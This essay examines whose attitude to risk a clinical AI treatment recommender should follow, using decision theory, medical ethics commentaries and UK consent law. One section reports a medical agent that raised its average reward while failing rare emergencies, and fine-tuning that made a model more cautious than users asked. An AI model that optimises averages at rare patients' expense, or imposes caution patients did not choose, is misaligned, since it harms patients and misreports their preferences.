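# Whose Risk Tolerance Should a Clinical AI Recommendation Encode?

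## Where attitude to risk enters a treatment recommendation

A treatment recommender is any software, from a risk calculator to a chatbot, that suggests or ranks treatments for a particular patient. Its advice depends on evidence about what each treatment is likely to do and on a judgement of how good or bad each result would be for the patient. When results are uncertain, these are not enough to settle which treatment to recommend, because two patients can agree on both and still want different treatments if one minds the chance of a bad result more than the other does. Such patients differ in risk attitude (or risk tolerance), which is the weight a person gives to the spread of possible outcomes, beyond how likely and how good each one is.

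When a program ranks one treatment first, the ranking depends on some attitude to risk, even if the developers never thought about it. People disagree about whose attitude it should be. Some favour the patient's own, and some a standard set by the medical profession. Others would apply a single attitude to the whole population, or have the software report the odds and let people weigh them.

### Treat or withhold

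In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, the philosopher Makins (2023) invents a case in which a doctor cannot tell whether a patient has "examplitis", which is mostly harmless and has no symptoms, or "caseopathy", which is severe and disabling. The doctor must decide whether to give the only treatment, which cures caseopathy, does nothing for examplitis, and has unpleasant side effects for everyone who takes it.

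Makins attaches no numbers to the case, so the ones here are hypothetical. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, an untreated patient is at 1.0 with the harmless condition and 0.3 with the disabling disease. A treated patient is at 0.9 with either condition, because the treatment cures the disease but its side effects lower the value by 0.1. Decision theorists call these numbers utilities.

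The standard way to combine utilities with odds is expected utility: multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results. Write p for the probability that the patient has the disabling disease. Treating gives 0.9 for certain. Withholding gives 0.3 with probability p and 1.0 otherwise, so its expected utility is

0.3p + 1.0(1 − p) = 1 − 0.7p

The two options tie when 0.7p = 0.1, so p is one in seven, or about 14%. The doctor should treat above this probability, called the decision threshold, and withhold treatment below it. If the doctor treats seven patients at the threshold, on average six lose 0.1 each without benefiting and the seventh gains 0.6, which equals their combined loss.

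The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in the 1970s. Their general formula for the threshold, restated in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is what a patient with the disease gains from treatment (here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6) and H is what a patient without the disease loses from treatment (1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1). *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended the method to cases where the doctor can order a test first. These cases have two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower one, treats without testing if it is above the higher one, and tests if it is in between. Makins's case has no test, so it has only one threshold.

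The calculation is slightly different for preventive drugs. For a blood thinner that prevents a second clot, Djulbegovic and colleagues apply the threshold to the risk of that clot. They calculate the threshold as the harm of the drug divided by the proportion of clots it prevents. If the drug causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients and halves the risk of a clot, and if a bleed is as bad as a clot, then the drug is worth taking once the risk of a clot exceeds 4%.

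### The same odds and a different answer

Ranking options by expected utility ignores how widely their outcomes vary. A certain utility of 0.9 ranks equal to a gamble that averages 0.9, even if the gamble might end at 0.3. Someone who ranks options this way is risk-neutral. In Makins's example, withholding treatment is the gamble because it can lead to the best or the worst outcome, while treatment leads to neither. A cautious patient therefore has a reason, not reflected in the averages, to take the treatment.

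Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, sets out a rule with room for that reason, risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, its value is

u(worst) + r(chance of better) × (u(better) − u(worst))

where u stands for utility. The calculation starts from what the patient is sure to get at the least. It then adds the possible improvement, scaled by a function r of the chance of getting it. The function runs from 0 for no chance to 1 for certainty, and its shape is the person's risk attitude. If r(q) = q, the rule is just expected utility. If r(q) = q², a 90% chance of the better outcome counts as only 81%, and the person is cautious (Buchak's word is risk-avoidant). If r(q) = √q, the same chance counts as about 95%, and the person is risk-inclined. With more than two outcomes the rule climbs from the worst upwards, and weights each further improvement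 by r of the chance of getting at least that far.

Applied to Makins's case, the formula makes withholding worth 0.3 + 0.7 × r(1 − p). Treatment stays at 0.9 because its result is certain. The patient should therefore take the treatment whenever r(1 − p) is below 6/7. For the cautious patient, this means 1 − p must be below √(6/7), or 0.926, so the threshold for p is about 7%. For the risk-inclined patient, 1 − p must be below (6/7)², or 0.735, so the threshold is about 27%.

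| Risk attitude | r(q) | Decision threshold | Value of withholding at p = 10% | Advice at p = 10% (treatment is worth 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | q² | 7.4% | 0.867 | Treat |
| Risk-neutral | q | 14.3% | 0.930 | Withhold |
| Risk-inclined | √q | 26.5% | 0.964 | Withhold |

At a 10% probability of disease, the cautious patient should have the treatment and the risk-neutral patient should not, even though they have the same test results and the same opinion of the side effects and the disease. Further study of the drug would not lead to the same recommendation for both unless it changed the estimated odds or outcomes. Below 7% and above 27%, all three patients get the same advice, so a recommender could ignore attitude to risk in many cases without harm.

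The square and the square root are convenient illustrations, not measurements of real patients, and a more extreme r would push the thresholds further apart. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, discusses the limiting case of a person who considers only the worst possible outcome. In Makins's case, that person would take the treatment at any probability of disease above zero. Easwaran also explains that, as long as r always increases with probability, the rule never ranks an option above one with better prospects at every level of outcome, so no degree of caution can justify choosing the worse treatment in such a pair.

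A cautious patient would favour treatment here only because withholding the drug is the riskier option. If the choice were whether to have an operation that occasionally kills in order to treat a stable discomfort, the same patient would lean towards declining it.

### Outcome values and risk attitude

A person's outcome values (how good or bad each result is, apart from its probability) also move the threshold, and their effect can look the same as that of a risk attitude. Suppose a risk-neutral patient finds the side effects twice as hard to bear, so that life after treatment is worth 0.8 to her. Her threshold is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, close to the risk-inclined patient's 27%. If the probability of disease is 25%, both refuse the treatment, and a doctor who saw only the refusals could not tell that their reasons differed. But the two patients need different advice about other decisions.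 If they must choose between two operations with the same side effects and the same average utility, the risk-inclined patient will want the one with more variable results, and the risk-neutral patient will have no preference.

Medical decision analysis has mostly accounted only for the values placed on outcomes. Djulbegovic and colleagues adjust the treatment threshold to the weight a patient gives the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease, but they still calculate it using expected utility. According to *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, which builds the pain of regret into the threshold, most studies since Pauker and Kassirer have relied on expected utility.

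Theorists dispute whether a person's attitude to risk is separate from how much they value the outcomes. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2017) describes the orthodox view in economics, on which a person who prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $0 or $100 must value each extra dollar less than the one before, so the shape of their utility function explains their caution. Critics reply that this treats two different motives as one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, two coffee drinkers both prefer one cup to a coin-flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee.

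*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) gives a medical example. One treatment is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years, and another has a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen. The patient values every year equally. The gamble loses 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral patient takes it, but accepting the sure loss hardly seems irrational. A defender of the orthodox view can still account for that choice by giving later years less utility, but then utility no longer measures how much the patient values those years.

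Expected utility theory cannot account for some common preferences about risk. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to the three sums yields both preferences under expected utility, but Buchak's rule yields them with r(q) = q² and, for instance, utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. Stefánsson and Bradley accept the criticism of the orthodox view but reject the separate function r. They hold that risk attitudes are desires about the chances themselves.

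For someone building a recommender, the dispute affects how to treat utilities from different sources. Some utilities come from gambles that patients say they would accept. The standard gamble, for example, asks what risk of death a person would run to escape a health state. On the orthodox view, these utilities already reflect the patient's caution, so adding a function r would count it twice. Utilities from choices without risk, such as how many years of life a person would give up for better health, do not reflect that caution, so averaging them produces risk-neutral advice whatever the patient's attitude to risk.

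### How a risk attitude gets into the software

Nobody has to write down a function r for a program to behave as if it had one. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, trace how value judgements enter clinical software at every stage, from the choice of training data to the way a doctor uses the result. Their main example is a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no clear hormone deficiency. His doctor might set the rare adverse effects of two years of daily growth hormone injections against a likely gain of little or nothing. The boy might think even the possibility of two extra centimetres worth the trouble. A language model will have some default answer for him, and a risk attitude can reach that answer by at least five routes:

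- Training goal: a system that learns to produce the best average outcome is risk-neutral by construction.
- Decision threshold: software that recommends Makins's treatment from 14% upwards handles every patient as risk-neutral, and moving the cut-off to 7% handles every patient as cautious.
- Human feedback: raters who reward careful-sounding answers teach a language model caution, whatever the patient who later consults it would want.
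- Options: a list with only "treat" and "do nothing" on it leaves out the further test or the period of watching that a cautious patient might prefer to both.
- Wording: "a 90% chance that it is harmless" and "a one in ten chance of a disabling disease" describe the same patient, but they may well lead to different choices.

The training goal is the most explicit of these. *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (Fang, Chen and Liu, 2026) notes that the average outcome is the standard objective for statistical rules that match treatments to patients, and that other objectives are more conservative. One of them, conditional value-at-risk, averages only the worst share of the possible outcomes. In Makins's case, with a 10% probability of disease, the worse half of the outcomes from withholding treatment averages 0.86, because a fifth of that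 half is at 0.3 and the rest is at 1.0. Treatment is at 0.9, so this objective now favours it. The threshold under this objective is about 7%, almost exactly that of the cautious patient. A developer could choose the objective, and so set that threshold, without discussing anyone's attitude to risk.

Training a model to maximize its average score can also produce failures that the average hides. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) trained a small medical language model on simulated patients to choose which questions to ask, when to stop asking and what action to take. When the reward depended only on the final action, the average score often rose while the model stopped asking too early and failed on rare, high-risk cases. A variant that encouraged more exploration did better on those cases at its best point in training, but it asked patients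 with minor complaints far more questions than necessary. The held-out set of acute cases contained only two high-risk ones, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Failures like these reflect poor learning rather than a consistent preference for risk, but they still endanger patients with rare emergencies.

Human feedback is harder to inspect. Yu and colleagues point out that a team of only about 40 contractors supplied the examples and rankings that shaped InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Such a team can influence a model's attitude to risk even if nobody asks them about risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, gave a small open model, Mistral 7B, further training on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The model had mostly described itself as risk-neutral, but after the training it described itself as risk-averse in 98% of its responses.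 It also put less money into risky investments, and telling it to be bold did not easily undo the change. The experiment is evidence that training for good conduct can make a model more cautious as a side effect, but it used financial tasks and an old model, so it doesn't show whether today's clinical systems favor or avoid risk.

Developers can also set a model's attitude to risk on purpose. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) trained language models on choices between lotteries that followed a chosen utility function, and found that this changed the models' risk preferences more consistently than instructions in the prompt did. The four language models in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) already differed in how risky their medical recommendations were before any patient had stated a preference.

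## The case for the patient's own attitude

Doctors identify and describe the possible outcomes, but they already defer to the patient on how good or bad those outcomes would be. If a pianist would rather spend a month in hospital than lose the feeling in her fingers, her doctor should plan around that, even if most people would choose the other way. Makins calls this the deference principle. Few people in medicine now reject it, and Makins argues that anyone who accepts it should also defer to the patient's risk attitude, because the same reasons support both.

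### From outcome values to risk attitudes

One reason to use the patient's own attitude to risk is autonomy. People have a right to run their own lives, so they should make their own medical decisions wherever they can. A doctor who has to decide for them can still respect that right by trying to make the decision they would have made. Makins gives the example of advance directives, in which people state what care they would want if they became unable to choose. These carry legal weight even when the instructions look unwise.

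A patient's choice depends on her attitude to risk as well as how she values the outcomes. In the treat-or-withhold case at 10%, a doctor who copied the cautious patient's utilities exactly and then averaged them would withhold a drug that she would take.

The other reason is beneficence, the duty to promote the patient's well-being. Philosophers disagree about how preferences bear on well-being, and Makins makes the argument on two views. On the constitutive view, well-being consists in having one's preferences satisfied, so a patient who prefers the less risky treatment is better off for getting it. On the evidential view, a patient can want something that isn't good for her, but she is usually the best judge of her own interests, so her preference for less risk is good evidence that less risk would be better for her.

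On the constitutive view, the case for deferring to a patient's preferences about outcomes extends easily to her attitude to risk, since a preference between two gambles is as much a preference as any other. The extension is harder on the evidential view. A patient knows from experience how bad nausea or a stiff hip is for her, so her preferences are good evidence about outcomes. It is less clear what she knows that would make them good evidence about how much spread is good for her. She may know that she worries, or that she would torment herself over a bad result she could have avoided, but worry and self-reproach are themselves bad outcomes, and a careful doctor would already have counted them among the utilities. This seems to be a reason to treat the two kinds of preference differently, though Makins sees none, and it leaves the argument resting mostly on autonomy and the constitutive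 view.

Autonomy can support much of the case for deference, because a doctor can defer to a patient out of respect while thinking her mistaken about her own good. Some theorists, though, think that the preferences Buchak's rule permits are irrational. Patients may make irrational choices for themselves, but Makins acknowledges that it would take further argument to show that doctors should make irrational choices for them. His conclusion therefore holds only if such risk attitudes are rational, or if irrational preferences still have the right connection to autonomy or well-being. It also leaves open which treatments a doctor should offer in the first place. *Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms* (2023) points out that this decision comes before any shared deliberation.

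### A desire or a way of choosing?

A more basic objection comes from Buchak's own account of what a risk attitude is. In her theory, probabilities describe how a person thinks the world is, and utilities describe how she wants it to be. The function r is separate from both and describes how she pursues what she wants when she cannot be sure of getting it. On this reading, Makins compares it to other decision-making habits, such as deciding at once, agonising, listing pros and cons, or going with one's gut. Nobody thinks that a doctor choosing for an unconscious patient ought to write a list because the patient would have written one. If caution is a habit like these, the doctor has no duty to copy it either.

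One response would be to turn the risk attitude into a desire by building it into the utilities. *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes* (2023), a blog post on decision theory, shows that this is always arithmetically possible. For an option with two outcomes, where q is the chance of the better one, multiplying the worse outcome's utility by (1 − r(q))/(1 − q) and the better outcome's utility by r(q)/q gives new utilities whose expected value equals the original risk-weighted value.

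But the post rejects the new numbers as a description of what anybody wants, as the treat-or-withhold case shows. For the cautious patient at 10%, withholding the drug has a 90% chance of the better outcome, so the utility of the disabling disease rises from 0.3 to 0.57 and that of good health without side effects falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The average is 0.867, as it should be. Yet these utilities describe a woman who minds the disease far less than the real patient does and is indifferent to the side effects, since a treated patient is also at 0.9. The real patient wants the drug because she dreads the disease and doesn't want to risk getting it.

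Weiss Goitiandia's *Should Doctors Take More Risks When Treating Risk-Seeking Patients* reports a more direct reply from Makins. Medicine presents people with unusually concrete options, and if a patient prefers one option to another because of the risk involved, her risk attitude seems to have something to do with what she desires. This reply appeals to an intuition that Buchak need not share. Buchak can grant that the patient prefers the drug and still say that r is only one component of that preference, and not the one that describes the patient's ends.

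Respect for autonomy might also cover how a patient chooses. *Choosing how to decide*, which concerns shared decisions at the end of life, notes that capable patients may pick between two treatments by flipping a coin, even though this is a poor method. But that permission covers only patients who flip the coin themselves. It would be strange to flip a coin for an unconscious patient because she used to make decisions that way.

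The comparison with lists and coins is weaker than it looks, though. If the doctor skips the list but still reaches the option it would have favoured, the patient loses nothing she cares about. But if the doctor ignores her caution, she gets a treatment she would have refused. A doctor trying to make the decision she would have made can therefore leave out her habits of deliberation, but not her caution, because it changes the decision. So for the autonomy argument, it matters little whether a risk attitude is strictly a desire.

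### Patients who dislike their own attitude

Makins is more troubled by two imagined patients. One always plays safe with her health and wishes she didn't, because she knows she misses benefits that require some risk. The other habitually picks the riskier option, in medicine as elsewhere, and considers this a foolish trait he would gladly lose. A doctor who followed simple deference would choose timidly for the first patient and recklessly for the second. Makins thinks this is deeply mistaken, because the choices would be bad by the patients' own standards.

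Makins's solution is to defer to the endorsed risk attitude, the one a person would want to have on reflection. The doctor should then choose more boldly for an over-cautious patient than the patient would for herself, and more carefully for a gambler. Makins adds that this also answers Buchak's objection, since people can have desires about their risk attitudes even if the attitudes themselves are not desires. But that argument proves too much, because the list-writer may also be proud of her lists and want to go on writing them, and the doctor still needn't write one. A reply to Buchak has to rest on the fact that a risk attitude changes which treatment the patient gets.

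The reasons for deference also apply to the refined version. Makins cites the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them. On the evidential view of well-being, a person who appraises her own habits draws on what she knows about herself, so her judgment should be at least as good a guide to what is good for her as the habits are. Philosophers who hold the constitutive view already needed a similar refinement to deal with the smoker who is trying to quit but badly wants a cigarette. Peter Railton's answer is that a person's good consists in what he would want himself to want, and this applies to the gambler too.

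### Objections to deferring to the endorsed attitude

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published the article with about a dozen short commentaries. In his response, Makins addressed two recurring themes: whether he defers too much or too little to individual patients, and how anyone could find out the attitudes he wants doctors to follow.

The most obvious difficulty is finding out what attitude to risk a patient wishes she had. Debrabander, in *On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes* (2023), observes that the original proposal was supposed to be practical as well as right, because doctors can reliably trace patients' attitudes. The refinement makes that much harder to believe. A patient's choices give some evidence of how cautious she is, but they may not show that she wishes she were less cautious. Critics ask what a doctor should do with someone who has never voiced such a wish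 and would be uncomfortable discussing it, or with someone who arrives unconscious. Even a patient who does voice it may be saying what she thinks the doctor wants to hear.

Makins replies that financial planners, management consultants and governments all have methods for measuring risk attitudes, so medicine should be able to develop its own. *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings* provides some support for this. It found that patients, carers and staff in ambulatory care and other acute services could discuss risks in a structured way and make decisions on that basis. They also tolerated less risk in decisions about health than in decisions about money, so a financial planner's questionnaire would probably overstate patients' tolerance for risk in treatment. These methods also mostly measure the attitude a person shows, so they would classify the gambler as risk-seeking.

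A procedure from economics comes closer to what Makins needs. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked people to make risky choices, showed each person which of their choices conflicted with the axioms of expected utility over time, and let them reconsider. The revised choices are meant to contain fewer mistakes and so better reflect what the person really prefers. Benjamin and colleagues tested the procedure on 596 Cornell students making hypothetical retirement investments, a very different setting from a hospital. The procedure also favors expected utility theory. A patient whose caution follows Buchak's rule breaks the theory's axioms even when she makes no mistake, so the procedure would keep inviting her to reconsider an attitude that she may fully endorse. A fairer version would show her what her caution leads to and ask if she is content with it,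 without treating any theory as the standard.

A developer designing such a test could also easily measure the wrong thing by searching for ways to measure "higher-order risk preferences", because economists use "higher-order" differently from Makins. He uses it for attitudes towards one's own attitudes. *Risk preferences and field behavior* (Schneider and Sutter, 2026) measures two higher-order risk preferences, prudence and temperance, which correspond to a positive third derivative and a negative fourth derivative of the utility function. Both are finer details of the attitude a person shows and have nothing to do with whether she likes having it. One commentary criticises Makins for not adopting the economists' definition, but the criticism fails because he is writing about something else.

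#### Where to stop

Some critics ask why the doctor should stop at the second level. If a patient's wish about her caution can overrule that caution, then a wish about that wish could overrule the first wish, and so on. This is an old problem for accounts of autonomy built on second-order desires. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two families of response and finds difficulties in both. Structural accounts, such as Harry Frankfurt's, focus on how a person's desires fit together, while procedural accounts, such as Dworkin's, focus on how the person came to accept them.

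Makins sets no limit on the regress in the article. In practice it seldom gets far, because few people have a settled view of their own wishes about how cautious to be. It sometimes matters, though. Suppose the gambler wants to be careful only because his family has shamed him for years, and he resents having absorbed their opinion. His second-order wish then seems no more his own than the gambling does. It would help the doctor to learn where the wish came from and whether the gambler stands by it once he sees that, which is roughly what a procedural account recommends. The regress is a reason to be careful about what counts as endorsement, but I don't expect it to affect many real decisions.

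#### Too paternalistic, or not deferential enough

The charge of paternalism is more serious. Most people have never thought about whether they approve of their attitude to risk. Critics say that if only endorsed attitudes count, many ordinary preferences are not autonomous, and a doctor may override them in the name of respecting the patient. The view would then permit the kind of interference that Makins set out to oppose.

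His response starts from a tension that any theory of this kind faces. If it ties well-being or autonomy too closely to people's actual preferences, it has to accept preferences that seem obviously bad for them, but a looser tie allows paternalism. Makins can avoid the worst of this problem without giving up anything he needs. The over-cautious patient and the gambler both disown their attitudes, so the two cases show only that a disowned attitude loses its authority, not that an attitude has no authority until its owner has examined it. A doctor can presume that patients endorse the attitude they show, and drop the presumption given good evidence against it. Someone who has never reflected then gets the same deference as before.

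The presumption does not resolve the hardest cases, which another commentary addresses. It distinguishes a patient who endorses her attitude to risk from one who wishes she had a different attitude, and questions whether respect for autonomy and beneficence support deferring to that wish. This doubt seems right. Deferring is easy when a patient endorses her caution, because she already has the attitude she wants. But if she wishes she were bolder, following that wish means giving her a treatment she would turn down if asked. She might want to become bolder gradually, by her own efforts, and not want a doctor to act as if she had already succeeded. Satisfying the preferences she wishes she had can leave her indifferent or deeply upset, and if the gamble goes badly, she has to live with the result as the cautious person she still is.

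Railton's smoker does not settle this, because refusing him a cigarette serves a plan he has made and is trying to carry out, while a patient who merely regrets her caution may have no plan. Obsessive–compulsive disorder shows how hard it is to tell whether a patient disowns her attitude to risk. Many people with the disorder judge their own behaviour excessive, as the over-cautious patient does, but recent research leaves it uncertain how far their attitudes to risk are irrational. A doctor who took "I know I'm being excessive" as permission to disregard those attitudes could be wrong about what the patient was disowning.

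#### Whether medical decisions are gambles

Other critics reject the whole framework of rational choice theory, which presents each treatment as a gamble over listed outcomes with known odds. Patients and doctors often do not know the odds, and they can order another test, wait a week or change course halfway. Fear and hope also shape these decisions, and according to another of the commentaries, the framework leaves them out.

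This is a reason not to treat a formula as if it captured the whole of a decision. It is a weaker objection to the argument for deference, which needs only the claim that patients care about risk in a way that their judgements of outcomes don't fully capture. Makins defines risk attitudes by the preferences they produce and stays neutral between formal theories, so he could give up Buchak's rule and keep his conclusion, whereas a recommender that computes with r depends on that rule.

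### The cautious patient who wishes to be bolder

Suppose the cautious patient has a 10% chance of the disabling disease and has told her doctor that she wishes she weren't so timid about her health. Her usual attitude to risk favours taking the drug, while a risk-neutral attitude would favour going without it.

A system should first check whether her wish to be bolder would change the advice. If she wants to be risk-neutral, her present and ideal attitudes lead to different advice only when the probability of disease is between about 7% and 14%. How much bolder she wants to be also matters. Her present attitude squares the chance of doing better. A less cautious attitude would raise it to a power between 1 and 2, and at a 10% probability of disease the advice changes only when that power falls below about 1.46. If she wants to be just slightly bolder, with a power of 1.7, the drug still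 scores higher, at 0.9 to 0.885. So the system would not need an exact measurement of her ideal attitude, which nobody knows how to make.

When the wish does change the answer, further calculation will not settle which attitude should take priority. *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes* examines a similar conflict, in which a doctor must choose for an unconscious patient whose attitude to risk may change with the outcome of the treatment. It considers the philosopher Pietro Cibinel's idea that the doctor should choose so as to limit the complaints the patient could fairly make. She has a complaint if she would have chosen differently and been better off, and the strength of the complaint is the amount of utility she lost.

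In this case, if the doctor withholds the drug and the patient has the disease, her cautious side can complain of losing 0.6. If the doctor gives the drug and the condition is harmless, her bolder side can complain of losing 0.1. The first complaint has a 10% chance of arising and the second a 90% chance, so the average complaint is 0.06 for withholding and 0.09 for treating. A risk-neutral judge would therefore withhold the drug. A judge who cared only about the worst complaint would give it. So would a judge who weighted the complaints with the patient's own cautious function, which makes them 0.114 for withholding and 0.099 for treating. Comparing complaints instead of treatments therefore leaves the dispute about risk unresolved, as the blog post also found in its own example.

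If the patient is awake, it is best to ask her which attitude to follow for this decision. The system can first explain that her usual caution favours the drug, that the attitude she says she would like to have favours going without it, and that they differ because of a one in ten chance of the disabling disease. If she chooses to be bold, she adopts the attitude she wished for, at least for this decision, which largely removes the doubt about acting on an attitude she doesn't have. If she still wants the drug, the system should recommend it, whatever she has said about her timidity in general. It should not substitute one attitude for the other in its recommendation without telling her.

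If she cannot be asked, the refined principle requires withholding the drug. Her general regret is not enough to justify that. She may have been thinking of holidays she never took or an operation she put off, and she may still be glad to be careful when facing a one in ten chance of disability. The recommendation should follow her usual attitude unless she has said something that clearly applies to decisions like this one, for instance in an advance directive.

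Software that predicts patients' preferences would not fill the gap. Some researchers have proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would predict what an incapacitated patient would want from how people's social and demographic characteristics correlate with their known healthcare preferences. Makins (2024), in *Algorithms Advise, Humans Decide*, argues that much of the dispute about it comes from confusing prediction with decision-making. A prediction can be evidence for the person who decides without making the decision for them. But a predictor trained on what similar patients chose would mostly capture the attitudes they showed in choosing. A doctor could learn from it that women like this one tend to take the drug, but would learn little about how many of them regretted taking it.

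## The case for medical norms and a cautious default

A doctor who defers to patients needs another guide when she doesn't know a patient's attitude to risk, and perhaps also when that attitude is extreme. Professional standards could limit which attitudes a doctor may act on, and could also supply a default when the patient's attitude is unknown. These are separate proposals, and the case for limits is stronger.

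### Reasonable attitudes

Ghinea's *What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes?* (2023), a commentary on Makins's article, objects that Makins ignores the possibility of an objective measure of health that could count against a patient's preferences. Ghinea accepts that preferences should guide clinical decisions, but denies that medicine is purely about satisfying them or that a doctor should try to decide as if she were the patient. On this view, a patient's attitude to risk must be reasonable before a doctor acts on it.

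The objection is stronger against deference on outcomes than against deference on risk. Even if everyone agreed on objectively correct values for the outcomes in the treat-or-withhold case, the cautious and risk-neutral patients would still choose differently at a 10% probability of disease. To overrule either of them, a doctor needs a standard for attitudes to risk as well as one for health, and medical training may not provide a standard for risk. A cardiologist knows far better than her patient how often a drug causes bleeding, but she has no comparable expertise in how much a 10% chance ought to matter. Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024) suggests that replacing someone's attitude with one's own is even harder to justify when one doesn't claim to know better.

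Some attitudes seem too extreme to act on. Mogensen explains that Buchak separates rational attitudes, which only need to be coherent, from reasonable ones, which must also meet substantive standards. Someone who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch a finger may be coherent, but is not reasonable. Buchak suggests that a person can reasonably care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half. At that limit, the function r counts a 50% chance of the better outcome as about 17%. For the cautious patient in the earlier example it counts as 25%, so she is well within the limit. A limit this loose would exclude the patient who thinks only about the worst possible outcome, but few others.

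### Who draws up the options

Sarela's commentary, *Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms*, starts from UK legal practice. Doctors need a patient's consent to treatment, so Sarela takes the real decision in Makins's case to be whether to offer it. The doctor sets out a range of clinically appropriate options, and doctor and patient choose from it together. Makins's proposal would therefore let the patient's attitude to risk shape that range.

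UK law gives the patient much more say over which option she chooses than over the range of options she is offered. Her right to choose rests on the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who was diabetic, had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not tell her about this risk. The doctor's policy was not to mention it because most women would then ask for a caesarean, which the doctor thought was against their interests. Complications during the birth left the baby with severe disabilities.

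The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The judges refused to apply the older *Bolam* test, which protects a doctor whose conduct a responsible body of medical opinion supports. They reasoned that doctors differ in how much they tell patients partly because they differ in how much respect they think patients are owed, and that medical learning cannot settle how much is owed. The patient is entitled to decide which risks to her health she is willing to run.

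They also held that a percentage cutoff cannot determine which risks are material, because a risk's significance depends on how the event would affect the patient's life, what she hopes to gain and what the alternatives are. Software that hid every side effect rarer than 1% would therefore omit some risks that a doctor has to mention.

A different rule applies to which treatment options a doctor must discuss. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court considered the case of a 39-year-old man who died of a cardiac arrest the day after he left hospital. His cardiologist had not suggested anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he had told her he had no chest pain and she had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. His family argued that she should have told him about the drugs, and that he would have taken them and survived.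 Some doctors would have prescribed them, but the court ruled that she had not been negligent because a responsible body of medical opinion supported her decision.

The judges illustrated the rule with a hypothetical patient who has ten possible treatments. If the doctor judges only four of them reasonable, and a responsible body of opinion supports that judgement, she need not mention the other six. She must still describe all four, not just the one she prefers. *Bolam* therefore governs which options count as reasonable, and *Montgomery* governs what the patient is told about them. Sarela's *Consent for Medical Treatment* (2023) notes that people often think of reasonableness as having a justification that would satisfy a particular audience. After *McCulloch*, the doctor's justification has to satisfy other doctors when she draws up the list, and patients when she explains the risks.

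The family's lawyers argued that deciding whether a treatment is clinically suitable involves a value judgement with which the patient may disagree (Incorporated Council of Law Reporting, 2024). The judges replied that identifying reasonable treatments is a matter of professional skill. Otherwise, they thought, doctors would have to describe treatments they considered unsuitable, patients would be given too much information, and nobody could predict which options a court would later call reasonable. *Disappointingly clinical* (Stanley and Forsberg, 2024) argues that the ruling contradicts *Montgomery* and splits the duty to inform artificially.

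Whether the lawyers were right depends on why the doctor left a treatment off the list. One judge quoted in the case imagined a standard treatment that is dangerous for a patient because it interacts with a drug she already takes. If another treatment works as well without the danger, no attitude to risk favours the dangerous one, so the doctor can leave it out without making a judgement about risk. In the treat-or-withhold case, a doctor who refuses to consider the drug below a 14% probability of disease excludes it because it is a poor choice on average, but a cautious patient at 10% would want it. If a responsible body of doctors also considered the drug unreasonable at 10%, her doctor could lawfully not mention it, and she would never get to apply her own attitude to risk.

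The law also protects cautious patients unevenly. A capable adult can refuse any treatment her doctor offers, but she cannot require the doctor to offer another. So a patient who fears an operation can turn it down, while one who fears leaving a disease untreated depends on her doctor to offer the drug.

Removing an option from a recommender is therefore a bigger step than ranking it low. Developers can reasonably use professional standards to exclude treatments that are ineffective or needlessly dangerous. But if the software hides every treatment below a risk-neutral threshold, it makes those treatments unavailable rather than just not recommending them. Under *McCulloch*, a doctor may not hide a treatment she considers reasonable but would not choose herself.

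### A list set by the state

A prescribing pilot in Utah shows an institution setting such limits for software. In October 2026 the state approved a system from Nolla Health that issues new prescriptions for acne. As Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's rules for twelve months, and only for the service described in the company's approved proposal. It also states that the state does not endorse the technology.

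The short list limits the harm a prescription can do even before the system knows anything about the patient. That seems sensible for a new technology, but it does not guard against undertreatment. A patient who dreads permanent scars might accept the side effects of a stronger drug to avoid them, but she will have to see a doctor to get it. The physician reviews check how often the software makes mistakes. Nolla could pass every review and still recommend treatments that are too mild for patients like her.

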